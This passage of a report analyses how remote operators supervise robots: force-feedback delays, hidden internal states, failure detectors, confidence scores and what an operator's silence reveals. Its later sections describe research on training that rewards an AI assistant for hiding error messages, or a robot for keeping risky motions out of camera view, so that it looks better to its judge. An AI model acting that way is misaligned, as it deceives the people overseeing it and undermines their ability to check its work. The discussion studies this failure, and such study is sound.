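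If the round trip takes 0.3 seconds, the handle pushes back with the force from 0.3 seconds earlier, which is too weak as the hand presses in and too strong as it pulls back. The hand puts in 24.5 millijoules and gets back 71. The handle's motors supply the extra 46.5 millijoules, which can throw the handle backward. The robot's finger follows it off the cushion, the push on the handle stops 0.3 seconds too late, and the operator presses forward again. Unless the operator's arm or the controller absorbs the extra energy, each swing can be larger than the last. For the same movement, the extra energy is proportional to stiffness, so a hard countertop adds more than a cushion does.

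Designers can reduce the force sent back to the operator and add damping, which resists motion and absorbs energy. FACTR's controller does both. These changes make light contact harder to feel. According to Servais and colleagues, da Vinci 5 users typically can't detect forces below 0.5 newtons at the hand controls. For comparison, in *Tool-tissue forces in surgery*, Golahmadi, Khan and colleagues (2021) found that forces in eye surgery averaged 0.04 newtons.

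A supervisor who is only watching could receive force feedback without causing this instability, because their hand movements don't control the robot. The feedback would still arrive late, and the risk of shaking would return when they took control.

### Force bars, vibration and onboard limits

Designers can also convert force into a picture, a sound or a vibration, without pushing back on the operator's hand. *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (2025) describes a screen with separate areas for the left side of the robot's hand, the right side and the total force. Each area brightens as the force rises and turns red above 80 percent of the limit. In one example, the display turned red because the right side of the hand was pressing hard against something the camera didn't show. A similar warning could have alerted the operator to the jar in the cupboard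 if the robot had a sensor at its elbow.

A screen warning helps only if the operator looks at it. A tone could reach someone who is watching another robot, and a vibration could reach someone who is holding a controller. In *Can you feel the force just right?*, 57 surgeons and novices tried instruments with several kinds of vibration. Vibration that grew with the force reduced average and peak force in sewing, but the kinds of vibration did not differ overall in moving pegs. *How does the modality of delivering force feedback influence the performance*, a review of suturing studies, describes displays that are green below 4 newtons, yellow from 4 to 6 and red above 6. It finds no settled answer about which form of feedback works best.

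An onboard force limit acts without waiting for the operator. In *Self-Sensing Compliant Anthropomorphic Hand for Speed-Dictated Shared Force Control in Teleoperation* (2026), a robot hand stopped responding to the operator's commands to close further after confirming contact with a cup, which took it at most 0.17 seconds. This control kept the cup intact in all three kinds of grasp tested, whereas the hand squashed the cup without it. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) describes a robot that stops when force exceeds a safety threshold. In 20 trials, people needed 3 to 10 seconds to take manual control after the robot had stopped, which would be too slow to prevent an overload.

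A grip limit of 10 newtons would protect the light bulb in Avdiu and colleagues' simulation, but might be too low to hold a heavy pan. If designers raise it for the pan, the robot can break the bulb without reaching the limit.

### The same label for two grips

*GIFT* (Sarusi, 2026) trained two policies on the same human demonstrations of holding a plastic cup. One policy received estimates of the force at its fingertips, and the other received zeros. Each policy held the cup intact in all 25 of its runs, so the outcome labels were identical. But the policy without force information squeezed about twice as hard, with a median grip of 2.55 newtons compared with 1.20. The test used one kind of cup in one position, and the grip values are approximate because Sarusi estimated force from motor current.

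A remote operator watching these runs would have seen no reason to intervene in any of them, so Expert Intervention Learning would label every step "good". RECAP, which uses outcomes, would count all 50 runs as successes, although it could still rate individual actions differently. A learning system with access to the force readings could distinguish the two grips, but it could not learn which was better from the lack of interventions or the success labels.

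The stronger grip could damage a more delicate object without anyone seeing it at the time. Kneuertz and colleagues describe an experiment on dogs in which grasping forces above 2 newtons damaged lung and liver tissue. Researchers found the damage by examining the tissue afterward. If the kitchen robot's grip leaves a hairline crack in the glass, the operator sees an ordinary lift and stays silent, and the damaging grasp gets the same label as a gentle one.

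## Which of the robot's internal states stay hidden?

Unlike a cracked glass, many of the robot's internal states leave no evidence for someone to find later, because they change nothing outside the robot until they cause harm. The table gives an imaginary kitchen case for each of six such states, in which the robot looks normal but is already unsafe.

| Hidden state | What the operator sees | Why it is already unsafe |
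|---|---|---|
| Reading of the scene | A clean grasp of a bottle | The policy is treating drain cleaner as cooking oil |
| Next movement | A hand rising beside a lamp | The coming movements will swing the elbow into the lamp |
| Confidence | A smooth reach for a wine glass | The policy's possible grasps are split between two places |
| Control mode | An arm standing still after a takeover | The policy will resume as soon as the operator lets go |
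| Recent learning | The usual route to the sink | Last night's retraining changed how the robot pours |
| Hardware condition | An arm holding a full pan | A shoulder motor is about to overheat and shut down |

Even a sharper camera would not show a remote operator how hot a robot's motor is. To hold a 2-kilogram pan 60 centimeters from the shoulder, the motor must produce about 12 newton-meters of torque, even though nothing moves. The heat it generates rises roughly with the square of the load. The picture looks the same in the fifth minute as in the first, but by then a protective circuit may cut the power, causing the robot to drop the pan. A low battery, which the camera also doesn't show, can have the same result.

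A display can show an internal state, such as motor temperature, only if the robot measures it. Measurement errors can also stay hidden. If a joint's position sensor slips by 2 degrees, the display shows the wrong angle with no sign of trouble, and a hand 60 centimeters from the joint is about 2 centimeters from where the software places it.

Misreadings of the scene can be common. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 1,258 failed runs of a vision-language-action model in simulation. In 37 percent, the robot acted on the wrong object, and in 14 percent it got stuck or made no progress. An operator who waits for progress to stall, as participants in *Q-OIL* tended to, has little reason to stop a robot that is quickly picking up the wrong bottle. The share of wrong-object failures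 depends heavily on the tasks, though. On a real arm doing eight tabletop tasks, only 1.2 percent of 254 failures involved the wrong object, and 57 percent were failed grasps.

### Movements chosen in advance

Many of these models compute a chunk, a short sequence of actions, from a single set of images. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, then takes new images and computes another. *FailureSpot* (2026) gives typical chunk lengths of 50 actions for the model π0 and 10 for a variant called π0-FAST, with both carrying out five actions before planning again.

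In the simulated tests by Podolinsky and colleagues, the robot carried out eight actions between sets of images, at 20 actions per second, so each stretch lasted 400 milliseconds. A hand moving at 0.5 meters per second covers 20 centimeters in that time. With the 1.5-second total delay from the earlier example, a stop command reaches the robot during the fourth stretch. The policy can't respond to anything partway through a stretch. If a child reaches into the hand's path just after the robot takes its images, the arm keeps moving until the next set, unless a separate safety system stops it.

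A display could show the operator the chunk in advance, as the one in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* does. But a policy that predicts 50 actions and carries out five replaces the other 45 before they happen. In successful runs, the replacements usually resemble the originals. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) report in *VLA-FAIL* that successive chunks often diverge in failing runs. The displayed path is therefore likely to be least reliable in failing runs, when the operator most needs it.

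### The operator's mental model

An operator who can't see these states has to guess them from a mental model, a set of expectations about what the robot can do and how it goes wrong. Looking at the same picture, an operator who has watched the robot pour oil fifty times lets it tilt the bottle, while one who saw it spill yesterday reaches for the stop button. The record of interventions therefore depends partly on what each operator has seen the robot do before.

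Training can make an operator's mental model of a robot out of date. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes a gap between what a robot has learned and what its teacher thinks it has learned. Suppose an operator corrects a robot's grip on mugs on Monday and the policy retrains overnight. On Tuesday the robot handles mugs well and the operator relaxes, although the same update may have worsened its grip on wine glasses.

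The operator can learn of such changes by watching the robot's new behavior, or from a signal that designers extract from the policy, such as a screen that highlights the places the robot has learned to reach. Korkmaz and Bıyık showed participants the retrained policy after each round. Watching a few runs can only update the operator's expectations about situations that occur in those runs. If none includes a wine glass, the operator will still expect the robot to grip one as it did before the change.

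### A good robot, a poor robot and 60 supervisors

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested how a robot's track record and the way it moves affect the corrections people give. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put colored shapes into matching holes. They thought the robot was learning from them, but it was following a script. They stood beside the arm and corrected it by pushing it, so the results apply only loosely to remote work.

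The script would have succeeded without help in 75 percent of trials for half the participants and in 25 percent for the other half. The arm also moved in one of three ways. Predictable motion took a short, direct path. Legible motion exaggerated the path so that an observer could tell early where the arm was going. Illegible motion first headed toward other holes. Each of the six combinations had ten participants.

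| Reported result | 75% robot | 25% robot |
|---|---|---|
| Needed corrections that people missed | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successful movements that people corrected anyway | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Path remaining at the correction, legible motion | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Path remaining at the correction, predictable motion | 14.2% | 4.6% |

The researchers reported that people corrected the better robot sooner and missed fewer of its errors. They had expected the opposite because they thought people would trust the better robot more. They attribute the result to people holding a good robot to a high standard and giving a poor one the benefit of the doubt. With legible motion, people corrected the poor robot after 14.8 seconds on average, which would leave about 0.7 seconds of movement at a steady speed. A remote operator with a 1.5-second delay would have been too late.

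Legible motion did not significantly change how accurately people judged whether a correction was needed, although ten people per group may be too few to detect a difference. People missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, perhaps because they were still forming a mental model.

However, the reported error rates are inconsistent. Wang and colleagues also report that 7.1 percent of the better robot's uncorrected trials were heading for failure, compared with 4.1 percent of the poorer robot's. The poorer robot was heading for failure in 48 of its 64 trials. If participants missed 11.3 percent of those, each left about five failures uncorrected, along with about 16 successes. Failures would then make up about 26 percent of the poorer robot's uncorrected trials instead of 4.1 percent. The same calculation for the better robot gives about 1 percent instead of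 7.1.

Swapping the two robots' labels throughout these error rates makes the calculation give about 4 percent for the better robot and 9 percent for the poorer one, much closer to the published pair. A labeling mistake would explain the mismatch, and it would mean that people missed more of the better robot's errors, as the researchers first predicted. The study is reasonable evidence that a robot's track record affects when people step in, but weak evidence about the direction of that effect.

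### Alarms from inside the policy

Software can monitor some hidden states directly, including a policy's internal features, which are the numbers its network computes while turning images into actions. *SAFE* (2025) found that features from failed runs tend to fall in the same region, even when the tasks differ. It trains a small second network to turn these features into a failure score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The threshold is set using successful runs and limits how often similar successful runs trigger an alarm, but it does not limit how many failures the detector misses.

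The policy's own certainty about its outputs was a poor guide to failure in the SAFE tests, though it would be the easiest signal to display. The tests measured the chance that a failed run would score as riskier than a successful one, where guessing gives 50 percent. On unfamiliar tasks, with the two models that provide a certainty measure, methods based on it scored between 50 and 69 percent, while the SAFE detectors scored between 72 and 84 percent.

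Seligmann and colleagues' detector needs no examples of failure. It raises an alarm if the features lie far from those in the training data or if successive chunks keep disagreeing. The first signal can catch a robot that moves smoothly in an unfamiliar situation, and the second can catch erratic behavior. On real robots, the detector's combined score for precision and detection, where 1 is perfect, was 1.00 with one model on a kitchen task and 0.63 with another model on a task with cups.

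An alarm is of little use to an operator after the glass has fallen. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore trained their detector only on the part of each failed run before the failure, and counted a detection only if the alarm came no later than the failure. The table shows their simulated results with a target of false alarms in at most 20 percent of successful runs. One method for setting the threshold also required the detector to catch at least 35 percent of failures in time. That method found an acceptable threshold in only 7 of 14 test runs, and its figures cover only those seven.

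| Threshold set for | Tasks | Failures caught in time | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms and timely detection | Familiar | 58.1% | 10.4% |
| False alarms and timely detection | New | 37.0% | 15.5% |
| False alarms only | Familiar | 72.9% | 19.2% |
| False alarms only | New | 61.8% | 37.2% |

If a home robot attempted 1,000 new tasks and failed at 50, the more cautious threshold would give the operator about 19 timely warnings and 147 false alarms, with no timely warning of the other 31 failures. In the experiment, 81 percent of the alarms on new tasks were correct, but more than half of all the runs in that dataset failed. As a robot improves and fails less often, a much larger share of the alarms are false.

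The detector did worse on the real arm. On new tasks, it scored 25.8 out of 100 on a measure of timely detection, where random alarms would score at most 20.

These detectors also share some of the operator's blind spots. The detector by Podolinsky and colleagues uses features computed from two cameras and the written instruction. Google's Gemini model labeled when and how each training run failed, based on video. If the elbow hits a jar outside both cameras' views and the task still succeeds, the detector has probably never been trained on an example of that kind of failure, so it would miss the collision for much the same reason the operator would.

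### Confidence scores that reassure

A more ambitious display would give the operator a probability of success. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) calls a confidence score calibrated if

P(success | confidence = c) = c.

Among runs with a score of 80 percent, for example, 80 percent should succeed. The study found that the scores it extracted from current models did not meet this standard without correction.

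Even a calibrated score can be useless for deciding when to step in. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) includes a dummy method that gives every run the average success rate. If a robot succeeds at 91 percent of its tasks, the dummy shows 91 percent every time. It had the lowest calibration error of the methods compared, 0.017, but couldn't distinguish a failing run from a successful one. The paper's own method had a higher calibration error, 0.062, but gave a successful run more confidence than a failed one 88 percent of the time.

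Huang and colleagues also used confidence to decide when to call for help, with a more capable policy as the expert. Without help, the robot succeeded in 88.7 percent of 300 simulated runs. Briefly giving the expert control in the 10 percent of runs with the lowest confidence raised this to 94.7 percent, while doing so in a random 9 percent raised it only to 89.7 percent. The researchers picked the low-confidence runs using complete recordings, so a live system would probably gain less.

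The same work found signs of a few highly confident failures when the lighting or the meaning of the instruction changed. A confidence display could do harm in these cases, because an operator who was uneasy about the robot's reach for the wine glass might see 95 percent on the screen and let it continue.

### Plans that don't match the movement

Some policies write out a plan in words before they act, but the robot may not follow it. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the plan is to pick up the soup and the robot grasps the cream cheese. In the paper's tests on familiar tasks, the written plans were always correct, and most failures came from the movements. An operator who read the plan and glanced at the gripper would have seen nothing wrong.

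The researchers' remedy generates ten action sequences, simulates the outcome of each and uses a vision-language model to pick the outcome that fits the plan. This raised success by up to 15 percentage points on tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways. The method needs a way to predict what each sequence will do, which the researchers had because they worked in simulation. They warn that the model can misjudge fine contact between gripper and object, or scenes where something blocks the view.

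A plan can also match the movement without having caused it. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning faithful only if it reflects how the policy chose its action. For example, if a self-driving car's stated reason for changing lanes is a fallen tree, removing the tree should make the car go straight. They reviewed 200 samples from a driving model before and after further training. The planned path often improved even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse, so the reasoning was at best weakly connected to the driving.

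Some words in a robot's written plan affect its actions more than others. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers corrupted a robot policy's written reasoning. Success depended on object names, but hardly on spatial terms or the order of the steps. An operator who reads "move the knife behind the board, then lift the pan" might feel reassured by "behind" and "then", even though those words may have had almost no influence on the arm.

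Timing can further weaken the link between a robot's reasoning and its actions. To save time, one version of the system in *Fast ECoT* (2025) updates its reasoning while the robot is already acting. In this version, the robot's actions depended less on the reasoning, probably because the text lagged behind the movement. Network delay would add to this lag on a remote operator's screen if the text and video didn't arrive together.

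### What displays do to the people watching

Some experimental evidence supports showing operators more of the robot's internal state. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) summarizes a study in which participants supervised a simulated delivery robot. Those who received the robot's reports on its own confidence completed more deliveries than the other groups. They also trusted the robot slightly more, which may have been justified because they used it more successfully.

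A simple signal may be enough to show the robot's control mode. *REALM* (2025) puts colored lights near the robot's gripper to show what kind of help it needs. White means it needs none, and red means the person needs to choose between two paths. A flashing button shows when the person can hand back control. A similar signal could warn the operator in the kitchen that the motionless arm will start again when they let go. A remote operator would need the signal on the screen, because a light on the gripper can't be seen when the gripper is out of the camera's view.

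More information can also make people feel safer without reducing their risk. *ReachVox* (2025) tested a virtual-reality display of where a robot arm could reach. Five participants said it made them more confident in their choices, but one warned that this confidence could lead to carelessness. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) tested markers that show people what a robot can see, and most of the markers made no clear difference to people's confidence.

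Every addition to the display also takes attention away from the video. The two-robot display by Zhou and colleagues already has six streams, and showing each robot's plan, confidence score and motor temperature would add six more things to check. *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) found that people's trust in a robot rose more after demanding tasks than after easy ones, and that they tended to delegate more to it after demanding tasks. The participants were building a pyramid with the robot, so the result may not hold for remote operators. If it does, a crowded display could make operators less likely to intervene.

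Alerts demand less attention than constant readings, provided the robot sends them at the right times. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), the robot learned to request help when it was unlikely to recover alone and a person was likely to make a difference. Participants reported a lower workload with these alerts than with alerts triggered by a fixed threshold or with no alerts, and the robot made more progress per alert than with the fixed threshold. But a robot that has mistaken drain cleaner for cooking oil and predicts success would have no reason to ask for help.

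## What can be inferred from silence when the view is partial?

When a robot mistakes drain cleaner for cooking oil, its operator may see only a successful grasp and let it continue. But operators stop many of the errors they can see, so their silence is still some evidence that the robot is behaving well. The strength of that evidence depends on four numbers.

Divide the robot's running time into short stretches, and call a stretch unsafe if it contains a hazard that a fully informed operator would have stopped. The four numbers are:

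- p, the share of stretches that are unsafe
- v, the chance that the hazard in an unsafe stretch is visible in time
- d, the chance that the operator intervenes when the hazard is visible in time
- f, the chance that the operator intervenes needlessly in a safe stretch

Hazards that the operator can't see, or sees too late, lower v. Looking away, or deciding to let a hazard pass, lowers d.

The operator stops an unsafe stretch only if the hazard is visible in time and the operator then acts, which has probability vd. An unsafe stretch therefore stays silent with probability 1 − vd, and a safe one with probability 1 − f. The share of all stretches that are both unsafe and silent is p(1 − vd), and the share that are safe and silent is (1 − p)(1 − f). By Bayes' rule, the probability that a silent stretch was unsafe is

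P(unsafe | silence) = p(1 − vd) / [p(1 − vd) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

### Ten thousand stretches

Suppose p is 0.02, v is 0.6, d is 0.9 and f is 0.01. These values are illustrative, not measured. In 10,000 stretches, they give the following counts.

| Stretch | Silent | Interrupted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 9,702 | 98 | 9,800 |
| Unsafe, visible in time | 12 | 108 | 120 |
| Unsafe, not visible in time | 80 | 0 | 80 |
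| Total | 9,794 | 206 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,794 silent stretches, 92 were unsafe. In 80 of those, the hazard was not visible in time, and in the other 12 it was visible but the operator did nothing. (The formula ignores needless interventions that happen to stop an unseen hazard. At this rate, that would occur about once in the 80 stretches.)

Before we consider the operator's behavior, the odds that a stretch is unsafe are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. If the operator stays silent, the odds fall to 92 to 9,702, or about 1 to 105. Silence cuts the odds by about half, multiplying them by (1 − vd)/(1 − f), which is 0.46 here.

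If every hazard were visible in time, the same operator's silence would cut the odds about tenfold, to 1 to 485. If no hazard were visible in time, silence would not change the odds. Perfect attention would help much less than a perfect view. With d raised to 1 and v still 0.6, the odds would fall only to about 1 to 121, because the 80 unseen hazards would remain.

Repeated silence may be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose the robot makes the same movement in ten runs and the operator never intervenes. If each run gave the operator a fresh 60 percent chance of seeing the hazard, each silence would reduce the odds of danger by the same factor, and after ten runs they would be less than 1 to 100,000. But a fixed camera that misses the robot's elbow in the first run will miss it in all ten. The silence then rules out only the visible hazards, and the odds never fall below 40 percent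 of their starting value, or about 1 to 122. An engineer who treated the ten silences as independent would understate the odds of danger by a factor of more than 800.

### Three percentages that are easy to confuse

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the silence hides danger? | 92 of 9,794 | 0.9% |
| How much of the hidden danger is due to missing information? | 80 of 92 | 87% |
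| How much of the silence carries no information? | About 3,960 of 9,794 | 40% |

A company with these figures could truthfully say that 99 percent of its silent stretches were safe, but this is weak support for implicit approval because 98 percent of all stretches were safe to begin with. The 87 percent figure is more useful for deciding what to fix. Better cameras or a faster connection could expose most of the hidden hazards, while a more diligent operator could catch only 12 of the 92.

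An operator's silence is no evidence about safety when the view would have looked the same with or without a hazard. Because v describes only the unsafe stretches, the 40 percent figure also assumes that the view is inadequate in 40 percent of the safe ones. In these blind stretches, the chance of danger remains 2 percent even if the operator stays silent.

Hazards may instead cluster where the view is worst, such as inside cupboards. If only a tenth of all stretches were blind but they still contained the same 80 unseen hazards, about 10 percent of silent stretches would carry no information. The share of silent stretches that were unsafe would still be 0.9 percent, and missing information would still account for 87 percent of the hidden danger. But a silent stretch in a cupboard would have an 8 percent chance of being unsafe, compared with about 0.1 percent elsewhere, so the overall average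 would badly understate the danger in cupboards.

### Unable to tell or unwilling to act

An operator may miss a hazard because it looks like normal operation, or may suspect one and say nothing. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyze yes-or-no judgments under uncertainty, distinguishes these two cases. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains the basic version, in which the evidence for a hazard is a number that varies around one average when there is a hazard and a lower average when there isn't. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. The criterion is how much evidence the operator requires before saying yes.

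Both can be estimated from the hit rate (the share of hazards the operator acts on) and the false-alarm rate (f). Sensitivity equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. In the example, sensitivity to hazards that are visible in time is z(0.9) − z(0.01) = 1.28 + 2.33 = 3.61, which is very good. Sensitivity to hidden hazards is zero, so the operator interrupts them only by luck.

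Counting only the collisions people catch can be misleading. In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (2017), people judged whether a robot arm's planned motion would cause a collision. Someone who always answered yes would have caught every collision, so the researchers also considered false alarms, which they thought would slow the work considerably.

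Suppose a manager tells the operator in the example to intervene more quickly, and f rises from 1 to 10 percent. With the same sensitivity, the operator now stops about 119 of the 120 visible hazards instead of 108, but needless interventions rise from 98 to 980. The operator also interrupts about eight of the 80 hidden hazards, by chance. Lowering the criterion therefore corrects reluctance but adds many needless interventions, and it does almost nothing about hazards the operator cannot see.

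False alarms can also help distinguish reluctance to intervene from a partial view. An operator who had a sensitivity of 3.61 for every hazard, but was so reluctant that they stopped only 108 of the 200, would make about two needless interventions in 9,800 safe stretches. The operator with the partial view also stops 108 hazards but makes 98 needless interventions, which suggests trouble telling hazards from normal operation. These totals don't show whether the trouble is confined to a blind spot, because an operator whose sensitivity was a mediocre 2.43 for every hazard would produce the same totals as one with an excellent view and a blind spot.

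Reluctance to intervene can be reasonable. Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot moving quickly toward a jar at the edge of a counter. A person is less likely to intervene if the jar is plastic than if it is glass, because less is at stake. In the worked example, the weakest evidence on which the operator acts is about 6.6 times as likely in an unsafe stretch as in a safe one. Since safe stretches are 49 times as common, the odds at that point are still about 7 to 1 against a hazard. Stopping the robot there makes sense if missing a hazard is about seven times as bad as stopping needlessly. When the evidence is slightly weaker, the operator stays silent while believing there is an almost 12 percent chance of danger, so even a well-informed operator's silence may mean only that the robot is probably safe.

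The formula treats d as a constant, but d can change with p. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, an earlier experiment found that people missed 30 percent of targets when 1 percent of images contained one, and 7 percent when half did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, attribute such effects mainly to a stricter criterion for reporting a target, not to poorer sensitivity. An operator's silence may therefore become less informative as the robot improves. If p fell to 0.002 and d to 0.7, silence would multiply the odds of danger by 0.59 instead of 0.46, although there would be much less danger overall.

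This may not happen to every operator. Caruso and colleagues describe a road-hazard experiment in which rarity made people more conservative only when they received feedback on their accuracy. Remote operators may get little feedback, especially about hazards they never saw. The value of d is also likely to be higher for hazards that stall the robot, since stalls usually trigger the interventions in *Q-OIL*.

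### What a log of takeovers cannot show

A company cannot determine v and d from its log of interventions alone. In the example, the log contains 206 takeovers and 9,794 silent stretches. Suppose a reviewer correctly judges 108 of the takeovers to be justified and the other 98 needless. The company then knows that pvd is 0.0108, or 108 of the 10,000 stretches, but many combinations of p, v and d have that product. The four situations below all produce the same log if f is adjusted slightly.

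| Situation | p | v | d | Unsafe silent stretches | Of these, not visible in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial view, responsive operator | 2% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 92 | 80 |
| Good view, less responsive operator | 2% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 92 | 20 |
| Very poor view, perfect operator | 10.8% | 0.1 | 1 | 972 | 972 |
| Perfect view, perfect operator | 1.08% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The log fits equally well with no hidden danger and with danger in a tenth of all silent stretches. A longer log would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the same product, pvd, where p is how often danger occurs, v is the chance that the cameras show it, and d is the chance that the operator responds when they do. Even a company that knew p could work out only vd, so it couldn't tell whether to buy cameras or train operators.

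This problem closely resembles one that statisticians call learning from positive and unlabeled data. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give the example of medical records, which list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed but usually not those a patient doesn't have. A missing diagnosis can mean that the patient is healthy or that nobody checked. In remote operation, a justified takeover corresponds to a diagnosis, and silence corresponds to a missing diagnosis. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) describes the same difficulty with few labels, which can mean that positive cases are rare or that they are seldom labeled.

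Researchers often handle this by assuming that every positive case is equally likely to receive a label. For a robot, this means the operator intervenes in the same fraction of every kind of hazard. A program trained to predict interventions would then rank situations correctly by danger, even if its estimates were all too low. Blind spots break this assumption. If the camera never shows the elbow, operators never intervene because of an elbow collision, and the program may rank elbow collisions among the safest things the robot does.

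Bekker and Davis also discuss a weaker assumption, that the chance of a label depends on the features of the case. If a company knew this chance for each kind of hazard, it could divide the takeover rate by it to recover the true rate. It would multiply the rate by ten for hazards that operators stop a tenth of the time. But if operators never see a hazard, both the takeover rate and the chance of a label are zero, so the company can't recover the true rate from takeover data, however much it collects.

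Reviewing only the takeovers repeats a familiar mistake in medical research. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* describes prostate cancer screening in which men have a biopsy only if a blood test exceeds a threshold, so there is little information about cancer in men below it. To separate v from d, someone has to examine silent stretches with better information than the operator had and check what was on the operator's screen. With the values in the example, a random sample of 1,000 silent stretches would contain about nine unsafe ones, eight of them not visible in time.

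### An installation error that the judge never sees

The discussion so far has assumed that the robot behaves the same way regardless of what the operator can see, but training can change that. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training that produced OpenAI's misleading grasp, when the judges who compare runs see only part of each one. A judge forms a belief about what happened in each run, estimates how good it was on average under that belief, and tends to prefer the run with the higher estimate. The training method wrongly assumes that the judge saw everything, so it teaches the policy to maximize how good its runs look to the judge.

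One of their examples is a software assistant that installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs those drivers. The judge sees only a log. The drivers are worth 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The assistant can also switch off the installation's error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. A hidden failure subtracts 6 points instead of 5, because the judge would dislike it more. Suppose half of all attempts succeed.

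If only the drivers appear in the log, the assistant may have stopped there, for a total of 1 point, or it may have hidden a failure, for a total of −5. If the judge considers these equally likely, a short log looks worth −2 points on average.

| After installing the drivers, the assistant | True average | Average as it looks to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries CUDA with errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 |
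| Tries CUDA with errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The last row combines an 11-point success half the time with a short log the other half. The judge values the run behind the short log at −2 points, but that run is really worth −5. Training therefore favors hiding errors, although showing them is better. The judge is not especially gullible, since it suspects a hidden failure half the time, but training would favor showing errors only if that suspicion rose above five-sixths.

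Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which a policy looks better than the truly best policy partly because the judge overestimates it more. They call the opposite failure overjustification, in which a policy gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. Suppose only 10 percent of CUDA installations succeed and the judge is 90 percent sure that a short log hides a failure. The assistant should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1 point, but the judge values this at −4.4. An open attempt to install CUDA is worth −2.5, and the judge values it correctly. Training therefore favors the open attempt, which gives up 3.5 points to show that nothing is hidden.

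"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if each state always produces the same observation, and no policy is best both in reality and in appearance, then the policy that looks best must inflate its performance, overjustify its behavior, or both. A kitchen robot might inflate its performance by learning a path that keeps its elbow out of the picture. It might overjustify by holding every plate up to the camera before putting it away.

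### What remains unknown with unlimited data

An obvious remedy is to tell the learning system what the judge could see and believe. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose attributing feedback to the behavior the person believed had happened. In the grasping case, the system would learn that actually grasping the object is good, but not that holding a hand in front of it is good.

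But even with a perfect model of the judge's beliefs, a system may be unable to infer the judge's values. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the error messages were switched off, so the system can infer only the average value the judge places on the two kinds of success. If the judge thinks both are equally likely, 21 points for success with errors hidden and 1 point for success with errors shown have the same average as the true totals of 11 points each. The judge would make the same choices under either pair of values, but a system that settled on the wrong pair would learn to hide errors.

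Lang and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons can't remove such an ambiguity. They then tested four cases with simulated judges whose beliefs the system knew exactly. The system found the best policy in three, one of them by luck in the researchers' view, but still hid errors in the case with even odds described above. The ambiguity doesn't arise in another of their installation examples, where the other comparisons are enough to determine every value that matters. When there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the judge's beliefs cause only small mistakes about the values.

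The cupboard with the hidden jar has the same structure. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 5 percent chance of a jar behind the frame. If reaching in is worth 1 point when there is no jar and x points when the robot hits one, it is worth 0.95 + 0.05x points on average. If intervening has no downside, a rational operator stays silent as long as this average is positive, which is when x is above −19. The operator's silence therefore shows that the gamble seemed acceptable, but the operator may still think a collision would do 18 times as much harm as a successful reach does good.

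### From comparing runs to watching one

Parts of this analysis apply directly to interventions. Operators, like judges, respond to what they can see and fill in the rest from what they believe. Many training methods then pair that response with what really happened. Both operators and judges probably also make more mistakes when the options are close in value. Lang and colleagues describe this with an S-shaped curve, as Korkmaz and Bıyık do for interventions.

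If silence is read as approval, an operator's inattention always counts in the robot's favor, because a distracted operator does nothing. Collecting more data only adds more false approvals. Inattention has a different effect when a judge has to choose between two runs. A distracted judge may choose at random, which makes the data noisier but favors each run half the time, so more data can average out the random choices.

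A judge comparing two runs makes the same effort whichever one they choose. An operator has to make an effort to stop a robot but not to stay silent, so silence shows at most that intervening didn't seem worthwhile. Judges can also look at a whole run before they choose, while an operator has to act before the outcome, using delayed images. And an intervention changes the run, so nobody finds out whether the robot would have recovered by itself.

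An operator who has watched one robot for months may have an advantage over the judges Lang and colleagues consider, who don't know which policy produced a run. Lang and colleagues show that a judge who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would be right on average without seeing anything. The operator is somewhat closer to that ideal, at least until the policy is retrained.

The proof about the two failures concerns policies that are optimal for values learned from unlimited comparisons, so it does not directly apply to methods such as Expert Intervention Learning and RLIF, which learn from different data. RLIF still seems vulnerable to deceptive inflation, because its policy earns the most reward by avoiding interventions, and it can avoid them by moving a risky motion out of view. This is an inference from how RLIF's reward works, not an experimental result.

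### What a go-ahead reveals

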